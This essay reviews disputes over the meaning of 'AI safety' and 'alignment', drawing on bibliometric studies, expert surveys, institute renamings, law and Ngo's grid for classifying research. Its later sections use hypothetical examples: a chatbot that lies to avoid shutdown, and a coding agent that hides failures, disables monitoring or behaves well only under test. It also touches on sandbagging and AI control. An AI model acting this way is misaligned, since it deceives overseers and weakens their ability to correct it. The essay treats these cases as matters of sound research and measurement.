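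Benchmarks scored the same way resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, especially when a language model graded the answers. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about which model is safer because one used multiple-choice questions and the other did not.

Poor measurement is only one possible reason for the weak correlations. Desai and colleagues point out that safety may depend on the user, the task and the moral standard, so two sound benchmarks with the same label could measure different things. Many benchmark papers describe what they measure too loosely for readers to tell whether a test is flawed or its creators meant something different by safety. For example, if one refusal test uses requests for insults and another uses requests for nerve-agent recipes, a model could do well on one and badly on the other even if both tests are sound. A buyer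 who saw only the word "refusal" would not know which result mattered for their purpose.

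## Disagreements about risks and research priorities

Critics who say that the label "AI safety" hides a disagreement about risks need evidence that people who use the label have different priorities, and that someone wrongly believes their priorities are the same. The critics have much more evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for a division between AI safety and AI ethics, which they describe as concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They collected papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and used a language model to discard irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45% contained only safety phrases, 46% contained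 only ethics phrases, and the rest contained both.

The researchers studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The two sides are of similar size, so the figure would have been about 50% if authors had ignored the division when choosing collaborators.

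However, 51% of these authors had used phrases from both lists and so belonged to neither side. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers kept 73.5% of their collaborations within their own group and ethics researchers 68.2%. This implies about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The match with the overall figure suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed half of the authors or assigned each of them to a side. Treating them as a separate group might show a less divided field.

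Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, so most of the dependence arises because a few people in AI co-author papers with a great many others, which would be true without any division. Their better evidence of a division is that chains of up to five co-authorships link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

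They trace the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that attention to extinction takes talent and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers object that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Both complaints are common, but co-authorship records can't show whether these complaints explain the separation. Groups that seldom write papers together may still share a goal, as road engineers and trauma surgeons both want crash victims to survive.

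### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) set out to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic indexes for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following references from 11 influential papers. They then excluded some papers, including those not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, and analysed the remaining 383.

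Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest of their eight groups concerned noise and outliers, as when an image classifier fails because some of its training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on existential risk and on machines that tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than its reputation suggests and that people should define it broadly.

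Their search partly determined this result. A search for "robust" will find papers on robustness, whether or not their authors would call themselves safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where people often write about existential risk. They show that a broad body of published work fits under the heading "AI safety", but not that the people who produced it share any priorities.

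Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, chose a narrow definition of safety. They counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, because AI companies use roughly this definition to decide which risks require them to act. They then used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, when they overtook papers on AI ethics.

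Silva and Oduro argue that the growing field of AI safety ignores harm to Black people. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none named Black communities, while 78% of ethics papers mentioned such harm. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which placed most work on social bias in the ethics category. Silva and Oduro therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers they found on race, and only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the others found that attempts to make language models less toxic harmed speakers of African American English, but they described even this harm, caused by a safety measure, as a matter of ethics.

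The study is also awkward for people who worry about catastrophes, because only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling hostile systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Another 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The figure of 28 understates researchers' interest in catastrophes, because Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main topic. They counted an interpretability paper only under interpretability, even if its author hoped to catch deceptive machines. They also left out workshops, preprints and company reports.

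Even so, most conference papers on safety do not appear to be about extinction or discrimination, and over a third of the abstracts described no harm. A supporter of any of Jha and colleagues' three alignment ideals could defend much of this work, and a reader often could not tell from the abstract which ideal the author held.

Silva and Oduro also reclassified 4,317 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's study. The table shows the results for the two main groups and omits 344 papers on explainability.

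| Roytburg and Miller's label | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

Roytburg and Miller largely agree with Silva and Oduro about what ethics research is, but barely a quarter of the papers Roytburg and Miller classify as safety meet Silva and Oduro's definition of it. Much of the work on noise and outliers, the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, would also count as reliability research. Any claim about how safety researchers behave therefore depends heavily on whom the study counts as a safety researcher.

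Harding and Kirk-Giannini advise that people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes should share conferences. To a large extent they already do. Silva and Oduro found 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. If Roytburg and Miller are right that the two groups seldom collaborate, sharing conferences has not been enough to get them to work together.

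### One community's idea of safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why many people associate the term "AI safety" with extinction. It describes a community that has grown since the early 2000s around the study of existential risk and the related ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good) and longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future).

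Ahmed and colleagues examined how the community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022, a fund attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, also supported the community with grants to many of its organisations, until the exchange went bankrupt. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group because she is interested in the ethics of technology. She ends up building language models at a company, then realises that the community behind the group is shaping how governments and journalists think about AI.

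A newcomer like her might mistake one community's meaning of "AI safety" for the only one. But Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture without measuring how many people share it, and they chose not to examine AI ethics researchers in depth. Their account is also becoming dated. By Silva and Oduro's count, 85% of the conference papers on safety between 2020 and 2025 appeared in the last two years, after the community had already become influential. Many of the people who wrote them may never have belonged to that community.

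### What experts say when asked

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

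People can consistently hold both views, since an exaggerated danger may still deserve some attention. But the 77% alone probably suggests more enthusiasm for research on catastrophes than these experts have. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. However, there were only about ten safety researchers, and most had taken part in the same fellowship programme in Cambridge.

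Field told his respondents that artificial general intelligence meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, but he did not specify what kind of "safety work" he meant when he asked whether they agreed that it often slows progress and wastes time. Only 17% agreed, but some may have been thinking of tests on self-driving cars and others of research on superintelligence. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Many respondents were therefore judging the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

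*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is part of a series of surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, about 70% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, according to the news site DailyAI. The survey described this research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than increasing its capabilities, with examples including both interpretability and long-term existential risks.

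This definition is clear, but it is broad enough that the 70% may not agree on what to fund. If 35% of respondents wanted more money only for research on bias and another 35% only for research on extinction, 70% would still have asked for more safety research. In TIME, Pillay (2024) reported that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". This overstates how many researchers agreed, and may also have misled readers about what they agreed on.

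Researchers rarely survey experts on how specific kinds of research compare. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey* collected ratings from 53 specialists on the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research, with each specialist rating only part of the list. By these ratings, the most promising areas included tests for deception and for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Such ratings are much more useful to a funder than a general endorsement of safety research, though another group of specialists might have rated the areas differently.

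The institute's website says this survey is about "AI reliability and security". The machine-learning conference ICML lists what appears to be the same study, also called *Expert Survey*, as being about "AI safety and security". Because the labels differ, readers would have to look at the 105 areas to find out what the specialists rated.

People who share a narrow meaning of "safety" also disagree about priorities. In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one of the people behind it said the survey was partly a response to disagreements over how the AI safety community was allocating its resources. Memos calling for more emphasis on risks from *aligned* AI had also been popular with attendees of the related meeting. Calling the field "AI existential safety" would make it clear to outsiders what these people fear, but it would not settle whether they should work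 on alignment or on what people might do with aligned machines.

### Lists that everyone can sign

People with different priorities can sign the same documents. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. Its contributors include Max Tegmark, who campaigns against extinction risk, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias.

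The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brought together an even wider range of people. Its many contributors include Alondra Nelson, who had objected to narrow ideas of AI safety, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. When Rolling Stone asked Hinton in 2023 about warnings of present harms, he answered that machines much smarter than humans were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

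This is good evidence that a broad label need not prevent cooperation, but much weaker evidence of agreement about priorities. The report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and gives no guidance on how governments should divide a budget among them. Despite its title, the Singapore document also mostly lists research worth doing rather than ranking it. A signatory who would spend 90% of the money on preventing loss of control and one who would spend 10% could both accept the same list.

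The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had reviewers from civil-society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Roytburg and Miller complained that it concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. The report does have a section on bias, so its writers considered bias a safety risk, but listing a risk doesn't show how important they thought it was.

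Such lists are incompletely theorised agreements. They won't mislead anyone who reads them simply as lists, but they could if someone cites them as proof that the experts agree on what to do first.

### Whom the word might mislead

A broad definition is unlikely to hide the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics from researchers, who argue about it in public. In a 2023 broadcast, Tegmark answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that "once we're all extinct", the other issues "cease to even matter". Lazar and Nelson have rejected this order of priorities in *Science*. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the term "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people interpret differently.

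Customers and voters have less reason to follow these arguments. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents about safety from three chatbot companies. They found that the companies described risks as wide-ranging and urgent, and spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments, while leaving it unclear who would be accountable. Their findings are an interpretation of the companies' writing and don't show what readers came to believe.

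Companies have to be more specific when they say which risks would make them act. Silva and Oduro observe that leading developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia is an exception, since its framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere's framework also covers discriminatory outcomes. Where a framework has no such provision, a customer might assume from the company's general statements that "safety" includes discrimination, even though no amount of it would trigger the company's safeguards.

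None of these studies asked legislators or voters what they thought "AI safety" meant, so the claim that the term misleads them is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test it by giving officials a budget for "AI safety", asking where they expect the money to go, and comparing their answers with the institute's actual spending.

### Bioweapons and content moderation

Some people objected to the broad definition for political reasons. In March 2024 a committee that advised the White House on AI held a panel on what the term should cover. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that one attendee worried the broader definition combined political subjects, such as content moderation, with non-political ones, such as preventing bioweapons. The attendee's concern was that conservatives might then see all AI safety as "woke AI". Google's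 Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men, and critics were already blaming safety rules for such results.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different problems and so need different names. He also suspected that bias researchers were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction to stop that work. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with existential risk, preferred to name each concern directly, such as deepfakes.

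Nelson replied that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had first established AI safety as a broad subject, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had then tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Each side's history is partly right. Researchers studied harmful software long before 2023, though many did not call their work "AI safety", and Yudkowsky was writing about human extinction more than two decades before 2023. Which meaning came first does not settle which would be more useful now.

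The attendee's fear that the term would become partisan soon looked reasonable. According to Axios, Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as removing guardrails that stop models from producing offensive speech. Someone who considers censorship the greater danger could sincerely call this a safety measure, so a politician could promise "safe AI" to voters who wanted opposite rules for chatbots.

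### Two institutes drop the word

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also continued to support alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

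When the government introduced the institute in 2023, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of the institute's evaluations. Yet Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the 2025 announcement that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the institute must already have been doing little about bias, and anyone who relied on the 2023 list was wrong about its priorities. This would be a fairly clear case of a broad label misleading the public. But Kyle may only have meant that the main projects would continue.

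In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He said the centre would still test models for national security risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would study foreign AI systems and look for back doors in them. His statement did not mention privacy or workforce skills, both of which Albergotti had found in the old institute's broad mandate in 2024, along with nuclear weapons.

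A month later the White House's *AI Action Plan* went further than the name change. It called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

These documents support only half of the attendee's warning. The word "safety" did become a liability in Washington, but both institutes kept biological weapons in their plans, while officials dropped several of the social concerns attached to them. People who had hoped a broad term would protect work on bias had more reason to be disappointed than people who had feared it would endanger work on bioweapons.

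Narrower terms might not have changed the result. An administration opposed to diversity programmes might have cut research on bias under any name. The documents also describe what the institutes intend to do, and the institutes' budgets might show different priorities.

The new names are not very precise either. "Security" covers both fraud and biological weapons, and "standards and innovation" does not obviously include testing models for their use in chemical attacks. The British announcement was informative mainly because it stated what the institute would not work on.

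### Undefined words in law

Laws can have broad titles without causing much confusion if their provisions are specific. Tech Policy Press compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The *Blueprint* calls for protection from discrimination as well as from unsafe systems, while the bill was mainly meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. But the bill specified the harms it covered, so developers would not have had to guess them from the word "safe" in its title.

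The European Union's AI Act is less clear about alignment. One of its introductory recitals, which explain the law's purpose, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act doesn't define this phrase or specify whether the intent is that of the developer, the business that uses the model or the person typing the request.

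An annex to the same law uses the word differently, requiring developers of these models to describe any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment seems to be a stage of training, such as RLHF, that a company can complete and document. In the recital it means that a model conforms to human wishes, and the company may not know whether it has achieved this. An official who confused the two meanings could mistake a description of the training for evidence that the model was under control.

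The practical effect is limited because recitals do not impose duties by themselves. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but the code leaves companies to judge whether such risks are serious enough to add. A legislator who had read only the recital could reasonably have expected discrimination to be treated the same way as biological weapons.

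## Defining the work by system, target, threat or method

The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, a phrase that would be much clearer if it specified whose intent. Some researchers want everyone who writes about alignment to specify such details, while others would define the work by its methods. Either change would make the terms more precise, but each has drawbacks.

Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

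1. Researchers should distinguish their aims for society from the properties they want a model to have.
2. They should acknowledge their disagreements about method, including how much speculation is acceptable.
3. They should say what they are aligning and to what, and major conferences should have separate tracks and reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment research.
4. They should use qualified terms for the proxies they study, and identify where a harm comes from.
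5. They should explain the different meanings of "alignment" to policymakers and other non-specialists.

### Naming the system, the target and the threat

People can often say what they are aligning, and to what, in only a few more words. Suppose a hospital says its triage software is aligned and a patients' group says it isn't. The hospital may mean that the software ranks patients as senior doctors would. The patients' group may mean that the whole triage process, including tired nurses who click past the warnings, fails the people who wait longest. Both claims can be true, and once the two sides have spelled them out, they can discuss the nurses' workload.

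However, a target can be as vague as the word it is supposed to explain, and "human values" usually is. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover also can't name the system they want to align, because nobody has built it. They study present models instead, so Jha and colleagues suggest a separate term, "preference alignment", for what these researchers measure. A system has preference alignment if it has something like preferences and those preferences are desirable by some standard.

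Using the word "alignment" without a qualifier makes it easy to confuse different questions about the same result. Suppose a chatbot in an experiment lies to avoid being shut down, and the researchers report a failure of preference alignment. Readers who consider an AI takeover impossible can still ask whether the chatbot has preferences at all, or whether the researchers chose a reasonable standard. Those who fear a takeover can ask whether the result reveals anything about superintelligence.

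One drawback is that readers may take the new term as a claim that chatbots want things, which is part of the dispute. Qualified terms also multiply. Jha and colleagues list thick, collective, socioaffective and decolonial alignment among those already in use. A newcomer could not guess what most of these mean, so a qualifier helps only if the writer defines it.

Identifying the source of a harm can change what people should do about it. Jha and colleagues give the example of facial recognition software that worked less well on darker-skinned people, who were underrepresented in its training data. IBM, one of the companies that made such software, had tested facial recognition with the New York police. Training on more varied photographs would reduce the errors, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to how the police use the software, and it might make matters worse by making the software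 more effective.

The recommendation about aims for society has a similar purpose. Some researchers want the field to focus on "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence to AI, and others want it to focus on the future of work. Neither is a property of a model, so a researcher who adopts one of these aims still has to say what she would change in the software.

Jha and colleagues also want people to be more open about speculation. Critics often contrast speculative fears of a takeover with concrete present harms, but Jha and colleagues think these differ in degree. Predicting how a hiring program will affect a society takes more speculation than measuring its accuracy, and even an accuracy score requires a judgement about whether the test resembles real use. This is true, but the difference can be large. Evidence about the hiring program may correct a bad prediction within a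 year or two, while a prediction about machines nobody has built may go uncorrected for much longer.

Explaining this to policymakers takes little effort, but it depends on researchers describing rival concerns fairly. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to do this even for concerns they find unconvincing. Officials would probably do better to hear from each camp directly.

### Separate reviewers or shared conferences

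The proposal by Jha and colleagues for separate reviewer pools seems to conflict with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's position mostly over who should judge the papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and would create new ones if the existing venues can't accommodate both. Jha and colleagues call in their introduction for conferences based on different alignment ideals, but their detailed recommendation only asks major conferences to divide their submissions and reviewers. A conference could do this and still bring everyone together.

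To support separate pools, Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller's finding that safety and ethics researchers form separate clusters. They describe it as a finding about citations, but Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship. Jha and colleagues infer from the clusters that the pools would probably match areas of expertise. Co-authorship is weak evidence for this, since people may also write papers together because they share an employer, a funder or a political outlook.

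Whether to split reviewers into separate pools depends partly on which mistakes they make more often. Outsiders may reject sound work because they don't see why it matters. For example, someone who studies biased lending might see no point in a test for sandbagging. Separate pools would reduce that problem, but insiders may accept weak work because they share its assumptions. Reviewers who care only about reliability may accept a paper's claim that reducing hallucinations makes a model more aligned, without asking whether the same training made the model better at deceiving people.

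It also depends on how often methods from one kind of research are useful in another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect this to happen often, and think researchers who study toxic language should follow mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. If they are right, separate pools would delay useful discoveries. If methods rarely carry over, mixed panels would mainly give reviewers papers they are not qualified to judge.

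A conference could investigate the first matter by sending 100 papers to both a specialist panel and a mixed one and comparing the errors each panel caught. Without such evidence, two specialists and one outsider per paper might be a reasonable compromise.

Jha and colleagues call Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the two literatures "premature", because nobody has established how far the literatures' aims conflict. That is also a reason not to separate them permanently. Jha and colleagues themselves don't want their three ideals to become fixed categories. Some researchers, for instance, want a "bidirectional" alignment between humans and AI, and a conference with only three pools might not have a suitable one for their papers.

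### Ngo's definition by approach

Ngo proposes a different solution in *Defining alignment research*. He thinks people can't reliably sort research by its effects, so he chooses two features of the research itself that he thinks make it more likely to help prevent an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI.

One way to define the work is by its focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance, but Ngo is concerned with misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. He compares this to cybersecurity. In principle every programmer could write secure software, but in practice security takes different skills and usually suffers unless some team makes it a priority. Rare misbehaviour is also hard to study. People can try to provoke it by attacking a model, but they will find only the failures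 they are skilled enough to provoke. Mathematical proofs of good behaviour would be more reliable but would require major research advances.

The other feature is a scientific approach, which aims to understand how models work rather than just make them work. Ngo considers this too broad by itself, because much of the science of training algorithms will mainly help people design better ones. He therefore narrows it to the study of cognition, meaning what goes on inside a model, as opposed to its behaviour.

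Ngo takes this distinction from psychology. Mid-twentieth-century behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only what animals and people do, not their mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses could not explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and Jane Goodall observed animal behaviour that seemed too sophisticated for Skinner's theory to explain. Ngo thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. Describing behaviour works well enough for narrow tasks, but when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, he expects people will need to describe its goals to predict what it will do next.

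Ngo combines the two features in a grid. The columns run from average-case through pessimistic-case to worst-case research, and the rows run from engineering through the science of behaviour to the science of cognition. The table gives six of his nine placements. The table's last column counts the moves, across or down, from each square to the corner for worst-case research on cognition. Ngo doesn't measure these distances himself.

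| Research | Cases | Approach | Moves from the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling (training larger models on more data) | Average | Engineering | 4 |
| RLHF | Pessimistic | Engineering | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause errors) | Worst | Engineering | 2 |
| AI control (getting safe work from models that may be hostile) | Worst | Science of behaviour | 1 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Pessimistic | Science of cognition | 1 |
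| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are) | Worst | Science of cognition | 0 |

Ngo defines alignment research as research near the agent-foundations corner and capabilities research as research near the scaling corner. This restores much of the terms' content, because a reader can get some idea of where a paper belongs from its methods, without predicting its effects or asking about its authors' motives.

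Ngo's classification surprisingly places RLHF, which Ouyang and colleagues used to align InstructGPT, closer to scaling than to alignment. It also places AI control next to the alignment corner, although Christiano distinguishes controlling a hostile system from aligning it. Ngo describes his aim more loosely elsewhere, as promoting "worst-case and/or cognitivist AI research". That description covers adversarial robustness research, including work to stop a bank's cheque reader from mistaking a 1 for a 7.

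### Amendments to the grid

The commenter who advised adding a machine's dangerous parts last also wrote a published review of the essay, agreeing with Ngo's general direction but changing both of his scales and adding two more.

- *Gears-level or surface-level* replaces cognition or behaviour. A researcher may adjust a setting inside an algorithm and find that performance improves without learning why. The reviewer wants research that explains the mechanism.
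- *Robust or fragile* replaces worst-case or average-case. It is often unclear which situations an average should cover, and a rare failure may have a systematic cause. Fragile methods rely on fixing failures afterwards, while robust methods are for situations where people can't afford any.
- *Two-body or one-body* asks whether research covers the human as well as the machine. People are confused about what they want, so the reviewer would like a theory of agents that applies to both.
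- *Precise or vague* favours mathematical and preferably quantitative statements. Precision isn't enough, since the formulas that predict how models improve with size are precise but explain little about why. The reviewer suspects that robustness already requires precision, in which case this need not be a separate scale.

The reviewer also doubts Ngo's emphasis on understanding deep learning, the technique behind today's models, because a safer route to AI might use a different technique.

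The robust–fragile scale is probably an improvement, because it classifies a method by how people will use it, which a developer can often say. The two-body scale brings back some of what Christiano's definition left out, such as Dai's concern with helping people understand their own values. But each new scale gives people another placement to argue about. Ngo's two scales of three steps each give nine combinations, and four such scales would give 81.

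### The risks of defining a field by its method

Defining a field by its method may exclude the method that eventually works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, almost two centuries before chemists isolated vitamin C. If people had defined scurvy research as the study of the disease's mechanism, Lind's trial would not have counted. AI developers might similarly learn by trial and error to make very capable systems safe, and most of that work would not be alignment research under Ngo's definition.

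However, the rest of the story supports Ngo. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Nobody understood the difference, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions. A remedy that people don't understand may fail when conditions change, and Ngo is concerned with systems that will be very different from those people can test now. His case is strongest if the first failure could be irreversible, since the navy had many chances to learn.

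Ngo's definition also builds one camp's threat model into the name. The worst case matters most if the main danger is a rare, hidden and disastrous act. Suppose a lending program wrongly rejects 3% of applicants from one ethnic group every month. The harm comes from the program's ordinary behaviour, so research to reduce it would be average-case engineering, in the same square as scaling. Ngo would probably call it applications research. He says he is writing for people who want to prevent an existential catastrophe, but a foundation that adopted his definition might pass it on without that explanation. The Engineering Conception of AI safety has the opposite bias, because it leaves out much of the theory that Ngo values most.

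Ngo calls the placements "inherently subjective". He notes that scientists have studied adversarial examples rigorously, but he classifies adversarial robustness as engineering because the best defences are makeshift. If he had classified it by the studies instead, it could have been one row down with AI control, next to the alignment corner. Researchers in adversarial robustness once studied attacks that made image models misidentify pictures, and now they also study jailbreaks. Ngo expects the main examples in future to be attacks that make models actively try to cause harm.

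These objections weaken the definition more than the advice behind it. Ngo presents his two features as criteria for deciding which research to prioritise, and turns them into a definition because he expects people to keep talking about "alignment research". A funder could use the criteria to rank proposals without classifying other work as not alignment, so the field wouldn't have to be redefined if some routine engineering turned out to work.

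### Rewriting a claim about alignment

Suppose a laboratory uses raters' rankings to train a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software, and announces that "this training method improves alignment". It could replace that announcement with five more specific statements.

| Part | What the laboratory could write | What people might then dispute |
|---|---|---|
| System | "We trained the current version of our coding agent." | Whether the result will hold for more capable agents |
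| Target | "We want it to tell users truthfully whether it has completed a task." | Whether it should also tell the developer, if the user would rather it didn't |
| Threat model | "Users may release faulty software, and a more capable agent that hid its failures might also hide sabotage." | Which danger matters more, and whether the second is realistic |
| Proxy | "On 1,000 impossible tasks, it admitted failure in 900, up from 600 before training." | Whether admitting failure on these tasks is a good sign of honesty elsewhere |
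| Contrary result | "We would withdraw the claim if it admitted failure much less often when it could not tell that we were testing it." | How large a difference would count, and whether the laboratory can disguise a test well enough |

An engineer and a theorist who had argued over whether this was "really" alignment could now agree that the agent admitted failure more often, but they would still disagree about what to expect from later agents. If the agent admitted failure in only 610 of 1,000 disguised tests, the training would mostly have taught it to behave well when it recognized a test, and the engineer would have to give up much of her claim. If the figure was close to 900, the theorist would need another reason for his doubts.

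The rewritten claim also lets us ask Ngo's question about worst cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks gave the agent a chance to disable the software that monitored it. Training reduced the number of tasks in which it hid its failure from 400 to 100 overall, but raised the number among those 50 from 20 to 40. Its rate of honest reports therefore rose from 60% to 90% overall, but fell from 60% to 20% on the tasks that a person worried about a takeover would care about most. A customer might reasonably buy the new version while that person argued against training any successor the same way.

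Raters may also reward an agent when it fails in ways they don't notice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a test for this problem called sandwiching, in which researchers choose tasks that a model does better than its supervisors but worse than an expert. Here, ordinary programmers could train the agent and specialists could then check its reports. If the specialists found many failures that the programmers missed, the training method would be unlikely to work on agents that know more than any human. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because no specialist could check the work of such an agent in the same way.

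None of these results would settle whether the agent is aligned in Christiano's sense, since it may have learned only which phrases raters like. The laboratory could look inside the model for signs that it has detected a failure even when it reports success. Until the laboratory has done this, it should not call the result preference alignment, because it has measured only behaviour.

The five statements are much longer than the original announcement, and a company has little reason to print them in an advertisement. A laboratory can also choose a contrary result that it knows will never occur. Reviewers and regulators would therefore have to ask for the details and judge whether the method could fail the proposed test.
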